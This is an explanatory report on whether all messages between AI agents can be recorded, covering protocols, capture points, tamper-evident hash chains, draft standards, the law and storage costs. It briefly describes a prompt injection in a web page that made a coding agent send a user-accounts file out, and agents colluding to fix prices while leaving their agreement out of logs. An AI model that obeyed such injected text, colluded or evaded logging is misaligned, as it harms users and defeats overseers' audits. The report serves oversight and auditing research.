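# Recording all traffic between AI agents: feasibility and costs

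## What agents send each other, and where it can be recorded

An AI agent is a software system that works on a task over many steps by calling software tools or other agents. Its core is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model receives the task and a list of tools, then outputs a request to use one of them. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model reads the longer text and chooses its next step. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a limit on the number of steps.

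Agents now also send each other messages, within and between organisations. Usually no person reads this agent-to-agent traffic as it passes. Some researchers and standards writers want operators to record it so that someone can audit it later. Whether anyone could record all of it depends on what the messages contain and who can copy them.

### One booking, message by message

Suppose a traveller who uses a wheelchair asks an agent to book two nights in Vienna, in a room without steps, for at most €300. The agent finds a hotel that has its own agent, and the two agents negotiate the price. Before confirming the booking, the hotel's agent consults a payment company's agent.

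The traveller's agent and the hotel's agent communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and which reached its first stable version in March 2026. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes four objects that the protocol standardises. The hotel's agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The traveller's agent reads the card and sends a message, whose parts can be text, raw bytes, a web link or structured data. It might send the request for a step-free room as a sentence, the dates as labelled fields, and a scan of the traveller's passport as a file or a link. The hotel's agent then opens a task, which has an identifier and a status such as "working" or "completed". It returns the booking confirmation as an artifact, the protocol's term for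 a task's output.

To find a free room, the hotel's agent has to query the hotel's reservation system, which it can do through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCP Is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026) describes MCP as a way to connect AI applications to tools, data and services. An MCP request contains a method (call a tool), the name of the tool (search) and the arguments (the dates). According to the A2A specification, in a sentence that Ghumare repeats, MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, and A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another. The hotel's agent both uses a tool and delegates work during one booking.

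If the traveller has a member's discount, the hotel's agent may need access to the member account, and A2A lets it pause the task until it gets permission. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare explains that the login should then arrive over a separate channel, because every agent in the chain can read whatever is in the messages. A complete log of the messages would therefore show the task pausing and resuming but not the password, which leaves a gap in the record but is better than storing working passwords in the log.

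Payment has its own rules, such as those in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. The hotel signs a checkout, which states what the traveller is buying and the price. The traveller's agent replies with two signed authorisations, called mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the hotel, and the payment mandate goes to the firms that release and process the money. The agent receives a signed receipt for each. A traveller who does not want to approve the final price in person can sign limits beforehand, such as the €300 ceiling, and the agent then signs the final mandates with its own key.

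### Where a recorder can stand

A recorder can copy the hotel's offer at the sender, at the receiver, at a gateway between them, or on the network. What it can read differs a good deal among these four capture points.

A recorder at the sender can capture messages before encryption, along with much that never leaves the program. Pirch and colleagues point out that an agent's internal transcript holds tool results and intermediate reasoning, sometimes with sensitive data that the user never sees on screen. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found that developers mostly build the recorder into the agent's own software.

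The alternative is to record the traffic from the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attaches probes to the library functions that programs use to encrypt and decrypt their traffic, and the probes copy the text in readable form. In a small test on one server, the probes slowed a coding agent by 0.4, 3.4 and 4.9 percent on three tasks, each run three times, for an average of 2.9 percent. The test covered traffic between an agent and its language model, but a message to another company's agent can pass through the same functions. *AgentLoupe* (2026) uses the same technique and needs no change to the agent's code, but it caps each captured piece at about 128 KiB, which a large file sent in one piece could exceed.

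The receiver has the same text after decryption. The hotel's recorder can also copy the query to the reservation system and the exchange with the payment agent, which the traveller's recorder cannot. A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque, so the traveller's agent gets a card, a task identifier and a series of status changes, but receives no information about the other agent's tools, memory or plan. A full account of the booking therefore needs logs from several parties and a way to match them. Wang and colleagues found that existing methods capture an agent's local activity well but exchanges between agents less consistently. In their view, logs from both ends are not a record of the exchange unless they also preserve how the parties and their actions relate.

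Shared identifiers help match records, and A2A gives every task one. The release candidate for the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) standardizes the field names for a trace identifier, which can be used to follow one request from the first program through the tool server to whatever that server calls next. Ghumare still lists tracing such requests among developers' complaints, because each layer keeps its own logs.

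A recorder on the network, such as one at an internet provider, captures far less. Agents that deal with each other over the internet usually use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that also protects web pages. The two ends first agree on secret keys and then encrypt everything they send. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* sets out the current standard, under which only the endpoints can read the data. TLS does not hide the length of the data, although the endpoints can pad them. The provider could record that the traveller's computer contacted the hotel's server at 14:02 and exchanged 40 kilobytes with it, but would learn nothing about rooms or prices.

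An organisation can still read and record its agents' messages by routing them through a gateway, a server that terminates the TLS connection, decrypts each message and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) now requires every request over the web to carry its method and tool name in headers, so a gateway can sort and count tool calls without parsing the body. Servers reject a request if its headers and body don't match, which makes it harder to mislabel a call. TLS still encrypts the headers, so the internet provider cannot read them.

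A gateway records only what passes through it. In A2A, the hotel's agent can report progress by opening a new connection to an address that the traveller's agent registered earlier. A gateway that handles only outgoing requests would never receive those reports.

With end-to-end encryption, even a gateway that terminates the TLS connection can't read the messages. The traveller's agent encrypts each message so that only the hotel's agent can decrypt it, then sends it over TLS, so the message is still encrypted when the gateway removes the TLS layer. The gateway can log times, sizes and addresses, but only the two ends can record the content. This is the root of the long dispute over police access to encrypted messages.

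### How much to write down

Records also differ in how much detail they hold. A metadata record of the booking would show who contacted whom, when, and how much data passed. An event log would add selected events, such as the hotel's agent searching for rooms, the payment agent approving a charge, or a request failing. A content record would hold the full text and data, including the sentence about the wheelchair.

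OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advise software makers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. The conventions cite storage cost, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and to user data. Developers can choose to capture the content. For live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, the conventions recommend storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and keeping only a reference in the log.

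A hash, a short fingerprint computed from data, can make such a reference checkable. The same data always give the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can run the computation backwards. AP2 uses a hash to tie the payment mandate to the hotel's checkout, so the payment company can link a charge to a particular purchase without holding its details. In a dispute, the hotel or the traveller's agent produces the checkout, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the original.

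A hash can reveal data that are easy to guess. If it covered only a room price in whole euros, an outsider could hash every price up to €1,000 and see which one matched. AP2 guards against this by requiring the hotel to sign the checkout with a method that gives a different signature each time, so the hashed data include something an outsider cannot predict. If the only holder of the original deletes it, the hash still proves that some document existed, but nobody can use it to work out what the document contained.

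Suppose the traveller arrives in Vienna and finds the room at the top of six steps, and the hotel replies that nobody asked for anything else. How far each kind of record would help depends on the question:

| Later question | Metadata record | Event log | Content record | Hash, with content held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the two agents deal with each other that day? | Yes | Yes, if it covers contacts | Yes | Yes, if the entry names the parties and the time |
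| Did the payment agent approve the charge? | No, only that data passed | Yes | Yes | Only if someone produces the content |
| Did the traveller's agent ask for a step-free room? | No | Probably not | Yes | Only if someone produces the content |
| Did the traveller's agent give away the €300 ceiling during the haggling? | No | No | Yes | Only if someone produces the content |
| Did the hotel change its copy of the offer afterwards? | No | No | Not without a second copy to compare | Yes, if the hotel produces its copy |

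The last row is why several proposals chain and sign their logs. Even a content record has ordinary gaps. If the passport scan was sent as a web link, the record holds only the link, and the file may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone looks.

### Creating, keeping, disclosing and reading

A demand to log everything can mean four duties, which may fall on different people: creating the record, keeping it for a set time, handing it over to a court, regulator or customer entitled to it, and reading it.

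AP2 specifies in detail how each receipt refers to its mandate, and it names the parties that may be able to supply these documents as evidence. It does not cover how long those parties must keep the documents or how anyone retrieves them. A traveller who complains after six months therefore has evidence only if the hotel, or the company behind the traveller's agent, happens to have kept it.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft standard, compares eleven existing sets of rules and likewise treats automatic logging, retention and anomaly detection as separate requirements. Retention periods vary. The payment card industry's security standard requires twelve months of logs, with three months immediately accessible. The US government's rules for its cloud services require twelve months in active storage and a further eighteen in cold storage, which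 is cheaper but slower to search. The draft recommends at least twelve months. It also notes that logs may contain personal data, so a long retention period is in tension with data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should hold no more personal data than its purpose requires.

Reading recorded traffic is a separate job from capturing it and needs its own tools. In one test, Zheng and colleagues hid an instruction in a web page that led a coding agent to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. The recorder captured 521 events, software merged them into 37, and a second language model read the result and flagged an attack. Without that last step, the events would have stayed in storage until someone had another reason to look at them.

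### What "all" would have to include

Even in this booking, with three agents and a handful of messages, it is not obvious which messages a duty to record all agent-to-agent traffic would cover.

The traveller's agent may itself consist of several agents. Developers often split a task among sub-agents, such as one to search and one to compare prices, which run inside a single program and exchange text without using a network. Zheng and colleagues monitored six such sub-agents working on one software project and had 3,153 events after merging. Whether a program contains six agents or one agent with six sets of instructions depends largely on how the developer describes it, and a rule that counted only messages between separate programs would give developers a reason to combine their programs. Sub-agents can also share information without sending messages. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota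 and colleagues, 2025) mentions a common memory store, where one agent leaves a note and another picks it up later.

Traffic is harder to record on private computers. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, runs on its user's own machine with access to local files, email and calendars. By May 2026 more than 360,000 accounts had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub, which indicates interest more than use. Its users can alter the code, and Pirch and colleagues note that the agent can too. A recorder inside such a program works only as long as the owner leaves it in place. A gateway belonging to the hotel would still record the messages that reach the hotel, but nothing that stays on the traveller's machine.

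Whether ordinary software calls count as agent-to-agent traffic depends on the definition. The hotel's reservation system is a database, not an agent, so a strict definition would exclude the query to it, even though that query is the only evidence of which rooms were free. Including such calls would make the record far larger. Developers download the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month, which gives some idea of how widely agents and tools are being connected, although a download is not a call. Agents and people also use the same systems. Honeycomb, a company that makes monitoring software, reports in the Model Context Protocol announcement that agents now make nearly 20 percent of the interactive queries it receives each month.

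AP2 counts a party as "agentic" if a language model handles the communication to or from it. The payment company in the booking could be agentic or not, since AP2 allows a payment processor to be run by a model or by conventional code. The traveller's agent could not easily tell which, because the protocols hide what is behind the other party's address. A rule based on this test would have to rely on each company's own account of its software.

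Recording is also harder to require when agents are in different countries. The traveller may live in Canada, the hotel is in Austria, and the payment agent might run on a server in Singapore. An Austrian rule could require the hotel to record its side, including what it sends to Singapore and what comes back, but would have much less power over the payment agent's requests to other agents. There is also no list of agents that could be used to check whether a record is complete. Ghumare points out that A2A has no standard registry. An agent finds another through a known web address or whichever catalogue its developer has chosen.

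## Proposals for a shared record of agent exchanges

Proposals to record what agents send each other usually start from harm involving several companies' agents. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket and no right to cancel. To claim a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents went wrong.

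An investigator can rarely settle this with one company's log. The user's agent may have logged a request for the cheapest fare followed by a business-class ticket, which clears that agent but not the agency or the airline. The airline may have logged an order for business class, which clears the airline. With both logs, an investigator could conclude that the request changed at the agency, even without the agency's help, as long as the logs showed that the two entries belonged to the same booking.

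Duraphe argues in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that the Model Context Protocol has no built-in standards for tracing and logging, so many companies discover only during an incident that they lack a record of what their agents exchanged. The trace fields in the protocol's July 2026 version help only if each program fills them in, passes them on and keeps a log.

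As with the step-free room in Vienna, event logs would not be enough, because only the message text would show where the word "cheap" disappeared. AP2's signed mandates and receipts, however, would show the price without any log of the conversation. The main reason to record messages as well is to capture what happens before the purchase, when agents pass on instructions, negotiate and delegate.

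### Who asks for messages and who asks for actions

The earlier proposals did not call for recording all traffic between agents. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) recommended giving users a ledger of their agent's actions, so that they could check its work afterwards without approving every step. Each ledger would cover only one agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) considered identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring, and activity logs that record selected inputs and outputs. It described more and less intrusive versions of each measure and discussed their implications for privacy and the concentration of power. The activity logs could include messages from other agents, since these are inputs, but the paper did not propose keeping every message.

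*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of narrower agents that delegate work to each other. It proposes that such agents trade inside a controlled market. The market's safeguards would include an append-only ledger, where participants can add entries but not remove them. The ledger would hold "transaction and decision logs", including the key parameters of each decision, so that overseers could trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents to the decision that caused it. Each agent would also have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner.

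That list does not include messages. In the Vienna booking, the ledger would record the sale, its price and perhaps the traveller's condition that the room have no steps, but it could omit the negotiation. Tomašev and colleagues also want software to search the network of transactions for signs of collusion, such as circular trades or price-fixing among supposedly independent agents. For that, overseers need to know who traded with whom and on what terms, and an event log can provide this information. The proposal is for a large future network, and nobody has yet built such a market at scale.

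*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also includes auditability among its ten principles for managing agents. The paper came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Companies that deploy agents should protect the logs and make them tamper-evident.

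Read literally, this principle covers messages between agents, since they are among an agent's inputs and outputs, although its stated subject is decisions and actions. It is less clear who would combine the logs. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that assigns tasks to several agents, responsible for keeping records coherent across agents and organisations. That works when one company runs the whole system. In the Vienna booking, however, the traveller's, hotel's and payment company's agents have different owners, and no orchestration layer covers all three.

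Three technical documents from 2026 go into more detail. The draft by Birkholz and colleagues describes the most complete record, with entries for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. Its message entries explicitly allow for input from an upstream agent as well as from a person. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log. An agent that delegates a task records the other agent's identifier and a hash of the task description. The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz falls between these two. It has a record type for conversations, including dialogue between agents, but allows the parties to register only a hash and keep the text elsewhere.

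| Proposal | Messages between agents | Actions and decisions | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's action ledger | No | Actions of one agent | Readable entries for the agent's user |
| Chan and colleagues' activity logs | Only if selected | Only if selected | More or less detail, depending on the version |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Not requested | Transactions and decisions | Chained entries with key parameters |
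| Singapore Consensus | Implied by "inputs" and "outputs" | Yes, with reasoning | Content, with protection against tampering |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with reasoning where available | Content, signed |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Yes, for dialogue | Yes, with delegations and changes of permission | Content, or a hash of it |
| Sharif | No, only hashes | Yes | Event details and hashes |

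Even the most complete of these proposals only defines a format for recording messages. A company that adopts it can still decide which conversations to record.

### What the law asks for

Existing rules do not seem to require a record of every exchange between agents. Birkholz and colleagues compared eleven sets of laws and voluntary standards, all of which call for automatic event logging. The broadest wording they quote is from SOC 2, an American standard for auditing service companies, which calls for a "complete and chronological record of all user actions and system responses". A strict auditor might apply that to agents, but the wording concerns how a system responds to its users, and SOC 2 is voluntary. Guidance for the payment card industry calls for enough logging, where possible, to audit an AI system's prompts and reasoning. The EU AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems covers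 events relevant to risk and to later monitoring.

The Singapore Consensus cites comparable guidance from China. Under a governance framework, operators of large-model services should keep logs of system and user activities. The country's national computer emergency team also advises users of OpenClaw to set up a complete mechanism for auditing operational logs. This advice concerns one program and the logs of its operation, though "complete" might seem to include messages to other agents.

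No provision quoted in either document requires a record of every message between agents, but both comparisons are selective and neither covers bills still before a legislature. The Singapore Consensus also describes regulators as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and full enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. The provisions it quotes support the claim about automatic logs better than the one about tamper-evident logs, since none mentions tampering. In the comparison by Birkholz and colleagues, the explicit requirements for tamper-proof logs come from narrower rules, such as those for card payments and US government cloud services.

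### How the drafts would work

All three technical documents are Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and a draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it. The February version of the Birkholz draft expired in August 2026, and the March version of the Sharif draft expired that September. The current Kühlewind and Birkholz draft expires in March 2027. None of these versions is an adopted standard.

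The IETF has been cautious about the subject. According to slides from a meeting earlier in the year, it had no standard for agent conversation records that works across vendors. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session on the problem, which the IETF declined on 6 July. The session went ahead at the November meeting in San Francisco as a "birds of a feather" session, in which participants discuss whether a topic needs a working group. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour for debate on scope and a possible charter. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) counted the identification of agents among the meeting's recurring themes.

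In the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz, each party records its own part of an exchange, and a shared identifier connects the parts without a central observer. In the Vienna booking, the traveller's software would first write an interaction record of the traveller's instruction, including the request for a step-free room and the €300 limit, and give the whole job a trace identifier.

When the traveller's agent messages the hotel's agent, it also sends the identifier, a reference to the record that prompted the message, its own identity, and the identity (or a pseudonym) of the person it acts for. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest carrying this information in web headers or in the access token, the credential the agent presents to log in. Tracing tools for ordinary software already pass identifiers this way, but they don't include who delegated what to whom or which permissions were in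 force.

The hotel's agent then writes its own records under the same trace identifier. When it queries the reservation system, it writes an action record. The reservation system separately records the request as it arrived, so an auditor need not rely on the agent's account of it. If the hotel's agent hands a task to another agent, it writes a delegation record with the scope and expiry of the permission it passes on. A fourth type of record covers changes of permission, such as the traveller's approval of a higher price. By reading these records in sequence, an auditor can see what each agent was allowed to do at any moment.

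An auditor investigating the room with six steps would ask each party for its records under that identifier and follow the references between them. If the condition appears in both the traveller's record and the hotel's record of the incoming message, the failure happened inside the hotel. Kühlewind and Birkholz design for this kind of inquiry after the fact. Their draft does not cover using these records to stop an agent while it is acting.

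Two optional additions make the records harder to fake. With attestation, the computer that produces a record supplies evidence of which software was running and how it was configured, which helps an auditor judge whether the record is authentic. With a transparency log, an independent operator adds the record, or its hash, to an append-only list and returns a signed receipt proving that the record existed by a certain time. A deployment can use both, either or neither. A company that uses neither, the cheapest option, has only logs that it wrote and stored itself, although the draft says elsewhere that accountability depends on an auditing service independent of the agent.

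### A chain of three entries

Within one party's log, Sharif protects the order and content of entries with a hash chain. Every entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))

JCS is a fixed way of writing out a record's fields. Without it, two programs could write the same record with the fields in a different order and get different hashes. SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, and "hex" means that the result is written as 64 letters and digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so its previous-hash field is empty.

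SHA-256 is too long to work by hand, but a toy rule shows the mechanism. Take the amount of money in an entry, add the fingerprint of the previous entry, multiply by 7 and keep the last two digits. Suppose the hotel's log of the negotiation has three entries:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traveller's agent offers €265 | None | 265 × 7 = 1,855 | 55 |
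| 2 | Hotel's agent asks for €280 | 55 | (280 + 55) × 7 = 2,345 | 45 |
| 3 | Traveller's agent accepts and pays a €50 deposit | 45 | (50 + 45) × 7 = 665 | 65 |

After the stay, the hotel changes entry 2 to €299 to bill €19 more. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now 78, the last two digits of (299 + 55) × 7 = 2,478, but entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, 45. Anyone who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch and knows that someone altered entry 2 or the link to it.

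The hotel can repair the link by writing 78 into entry 3. That changes the fingerprint of entry 3 to the last two digits of (50 + 78) × 7 = 896, which is 96. If the log had later entries, the hotel would have to rewrite those too, which a computer can do in moments. The rewritten log then passes every check of the chain, but anyone else who has a copy of the original final fingerprint, 65, can detect the change.

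Under the toy rule, an asking price of €380 would also give entry 2 the fingerprint 45, so the hotel could substitute that price without breaking the chain. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash.

Sharif therefore recommends closing each session with a hash that covers the whole chain and storing it in a separate append-only system. The closing entry should also give the number of records, because deleting the last few entries leaves a shorter chain that is still intact. A session without a closing entry counts as "orphaned", and monitoring software should flag it.

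An agent can also sign an entry with a private key that only it should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a separate company stores the hotel's log, it cannot change a signed entry unnoticed. The hotel still can, because it controls its own agent's key and can sign the altered version. But it cannot forge an acceptance signed by the traveller's agent. If that acceptance contained the fingerprint 45, the hotel could not alter the €280 offer unnoticed. Signatures are optional in Sharif's format, and each chain belongs to a single agent, so this protection depends on the parties exchanging and keeping each other's signed messages.

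Birkholz and colleagues instead put a whole record, with all the messages and tool calls of a session, in a signed envelope. Any later change invalidates the signature. The signature doesn't reveal edits the operator made before signing, so the protection begins later than in a chain whose fingerprints the operator sends to another party during the session.

Deleting an entry breaks any hash chain. Where privacy law requires an operator to erase an entry, Sharif replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps its identifier, time and original hash, and software that checks the chain then accepts the break. An operator could use the same procedure to remove an embarrassing entry. The tombstone would show when the entry was deleted and the reason given, but an auditor would have to check whether anyone had really requested the deletion.

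### Entries that nobody writes

These measures protect only the entries that an agent logs, and they protect false entries as well as true ones. If the hotel's agent never logs the request for a step-free room, the hotel's chain still runs from the first offer to the deposit without a gap, and every hash matches. Sharif's format allows no breaks in the chain and calls for an error entry after a crash, but an agent that writes its own chain can leave out a message without causing a break.

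An auditor who compares the two logs will see that the traveller's contains the request and the hotel's doesn't. This catches an omission by one side, but it doesn't show which side is at fault, because the hotel can reply that the message never arrived or that the traveller added it afterwards. A signature by the traveller's agent proves who wrote the message, and a receipt from an independent log could prove that it existed before the booking, but neither proves that the hotel received it.

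To close that gap, the hotel's agent would have to sign an acknowledgement containing the hash of what it received. The traveller's agent could refuse to pay until it had one, which would give the hotel a reason to cooperate. These acknowledgements resemble AP2's receipts, extended from payments to ordinary messages, and would require an extra reply for each message that matters.

Another option in the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz has a similar effect. Each agent can run its own store and send its records to the other agent's store over their existing connection. The traveller's side would then hold a copy of the hotel's record from the time of the booking, so the hotel could not later change its own copy unnoticed. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that this requires more trust in the two parties than an external store would, because each store belongs to the company whose agent it records.

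Comparing the two sides' records won't reveal a message that both left out. The traveller and the hotel have little reason to omit the same message, but two hotels whose agents agree to keep prices up do, because both owners gain from the agreement and would prefer to have no record of it. Tomašev and colleagues worry about this kind of collusion. A ledger written by the participants would contain the resulting sales but not the agreement.

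An auditor may still be able to tell from a third party's log that a message is missing, though not what it said. If the hotel's agent contacts the payment company because of a message that both sides left out of their logs, the payment company's record refers to an earlier message that nobody can produce. Two parties who planned ahead could change that reference before sending it, and an agreement that never leads to a call to anyone else leaves no reference. Kühlewind and Birkholz say they do not solve the case of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who collude across all roles.

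### Recording by someone else

One solution is to have a gateway keep the record instead of the parties. The gateway carries all their traffic and copies each message before either side can decide to leave it out. This also captures failed requests and rejected offers, which a party might think too trivial to log. Within one company this is fairly easy, since the company can block connections that avoid the gateway.

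Between companies, someone has to own the gateway. If the hotel owns it, the hotel can delete what it recorded, so the traveller gains little. A neutral operator would have less reason to delete anything, but it would have to decrypt the messages. It would then hold the passport scans and negotiating positions of everyone who used the gateway, and a thief or dishonest employee could find them all in one place. The Singapore Consensus cites a warning from Google that logs become targets because they contain tool parameters and user inputs. End-to-end encryption would avoid that risk but reduce the gateway's record to metadata.

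Tomašev and colleagues can make fuller use of gateways because they assume a closed market, in which every channel to the outside is defined and monitored. Requests between some parts of the market would have to pass through a gateway that deliberately slows them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the market is valuable because its agents can affect the real world, but that every channel that lets them do this is also a way out. An agent that can rent a server or send an email outside the market can hold a conversation there.

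An independent witness needs to see much less. The transparency log in the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz can work from hashes alone, so its operator never needs to read about the wheelchair or the price. Such a log usually combines the hashes of its records in pairs, then repeatedly combines the results in pairs until a single hash represents the whole log. To show that a record is in the log, the operator supplies the other hashes needed to compute that final hash from the record. This takes three hashes for a log with eight records and twenty for one with about a million, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. An auditor can therefore check one booking without downloading all the others.

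A witness can attest only to records that someone submits. Parties can't later change or deny a record it has witnessed, so a party that wants to leave a record out has to decide before it knows whether there will be a dispute. This helps against a hotel that edits its logs after a complaint, but does little against two hotels that planned from the start to fix prices.

Hood (2026) proposes an independent log in which the audited party cannot forge its own records. The entries concern an agent's identity and record when someone created the agent, changed its status or revoked it. They could establish whether the hotel's agent was validly registered on the day of the booking, but not what the agent agreed to.

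A dishonest witness could show the traveller one version of the log and the hotel another. Where this risk matters, Kühlewind and Birkholz advise registering records with several transparency services and checking that they agree, which increases both the number of registrations and the number of companies that know about them. Even a log of hashes reveals that something happened at a certain time. Companies that compare their records could also use the trace identifier to follow one traveller from the hotel to the airline to the pharmacy. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the identifier so that only an auditor can read it. Both make tracking harder, but the parties then have to trust whoever holds the key or the list that matches the identifiers.

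The delay depends on when an agent has to register its records. If registration took a tenth of a second, and both agents waited for a receipt before sending each of twenty messages, the booking would take two seconds longer. A traveller would hardly notice, but the waits would noticeably slow agents that exchange thousands of messages an hour. Kühlewind and Birkholz want consequential records registered before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as network conditions permit. The second option removes the wait but gives the party a short time to change or drop the record. Sharif's closing hash needs only one registration per session, but until the session ends there is nothing outside the company to check its agent's records against.

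Companies that accept these costs compete with others that don't. Tomašev and colleagues, writing about safety checks in general, warn that if checks make an agent slower and more expensive to run, careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They propose a safety certificate that customers would pay more for, but concede that it is hard to price because the costs and risks of a complex task can't always be estimated in advance.

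## What storing and reading the records would cost

The cost of a record depends first on how much agents write, and few people have published measurements. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined every transcript that the coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor had left on the first author's workstation. The transcripts covered 45 sessions of ordinary work at Intel between 23 April and 5 October 2026. The agent ran tools 20,577 times, and the transcripts contained 102,233 records and took up 76.1 megabytes. At $0.02 per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, storing them would cost about 0.15 cents a month.

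### One developer's ledger

Khan and K S built a prototype that turns such transcripts into a tamper-evident event log they call a ledger. An event might record that the agent edited a file, with the time, the session and a hash of the file's location. Before the program writes anything, a filter drops prompts, messages, commands and tool output, and replaces whatever still looks like a password or access key with a placeholder. A hash chain like Sharif's then links the events. The ledger also records requests and outcomes separately. Of 3,548 edits the agent requested, 40 never succeeded, and a recorder that logged only requests would show them as done.

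The ledger holds 42,398 events in 15.2 megabytes, a fifth the size of the transcripts. On one laptop core, the program took 2.34 seconds to convert and filter the transcripts, 0.45 seconds to write the ledger and 0.34 seconds to check the whole chain. When the researchers altered one entry in the middle, the check detected the change. They conclude that, at this scale, overhead is not a reason to avoid keeping a durable and verifiable history.

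That seems right for an event log. But the log saves space by leaving out the content, so the 15.2-megabyte figure is a poor guide to how much storage a content record would need. An operator who wanted both the ledger and the transcripts would store 91.3 megabytes.

Leaving out the content also limits what people can learn from the records later. Khan and K S measured how often the agent changed code and then stopped without checking its work. Their first set of rules put the figure at 42.1 percent of code-editing episodes. They then read samples of the agent's actions, found that the rules had missed many genuine checks, and revised them until the figure fell to 25.1 percent (23.4 percent after a correction for remaining errors). The revisions depended on the text of the agent's commands, which the ledger omits, so nobody could have made them from the ledger alone.

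The transcripts were dangerous to keep because 1,326 records, spread across 16 of the 45 sessions, contained strings that looked like credentials. Some may be harmless, since the search also counted any text that appeared to set a password, but 208 were high-confidence matches for access tokens, involving only five different tokens. Of the 1,326 records, 44 were the developer's prompts, 654 were the agent's messages and 628 were instructions the agent sent to tools, so the agent did most of the copying. A2A's separate channel for logins would not prevent this, because a user can still paste a key into a request.

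Khan and K S searched the ledger for known credential patterns and found none. A key in an unfamiliar format could have escaped both the filter and the search, but the ledger holds almost no text, so there are few places where one could appear. A content record lacks that protection, so its operator would have to rely on the filter. Khan and K S list better detection, based on context and on how random a string looks, as future work.

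This corpus comes from one person using one agent product for a few kinds of work, mostly around testing computer chips. A person's prompt started every episode, so the corpus has almost no evidence of how agents from different companies deal with each other. Six of the 45 transcripts hold 48.1 percent of the bytes. A single evaluation can produce nearly as much text as this developer did in five months. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analysed one test of AI research skills in which the agents generated almost 13 million tokens, or about 52 megabytes at four bytes per token. A worldwide estimate that multiplied this developer's 14 megabytes a month by the number of developers could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

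### A formula for storage

It is easier to start from the total number of tokens that AI systems process:

monthly cost = tokens per month × bytes per token × months kept × copies × price per gigabyte per month

If the total is 10^15 tokens a month, each month's text takes up about 4 petabytes (4 million gigabytes), since a token is about four characters of English and each character takes one byte. Keeping six months of text takes 24 petabytes, or 72 with three copies. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storage costs $240,000 in the first month, for 12 petabytes, and rises to $1.44 million a month once the store holds six months of text.

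These inputs are assumptions, but two of them can be compared with published figures from about a year ago. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing about 1.3 × 10^15 tokens a month. The world's total in late 2026 is presumably several times that. Amazon's cloud business listed its standard storage in October 2025 at $0.021 per gigabyte a month for its largest customers, and its slowest archive at about $0.001. The formula multiplies its inputs, so the cost rises in proportion to the number of tokens.

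| Assumptions | Data stored | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 tokens a month, six months, three copies, $0.02 | 72 petabytes | $1.44 million |
| Google's volume and Amazon's standard price from 2025 | 94 petabytes | $1.97 million |
| Ten times as many tokens as in the first row | 720 petabytes | $14.4 million |
| First row, but kept for twelve months | 144 petabytes | $2.88 million |
| Twelve months in standard storage, then eighteen in the archive | 360 petabytes | $3.10 million |
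| First row, but only 5 percent of tokens pass between agents | 3.6 petabytes | $72,000 |

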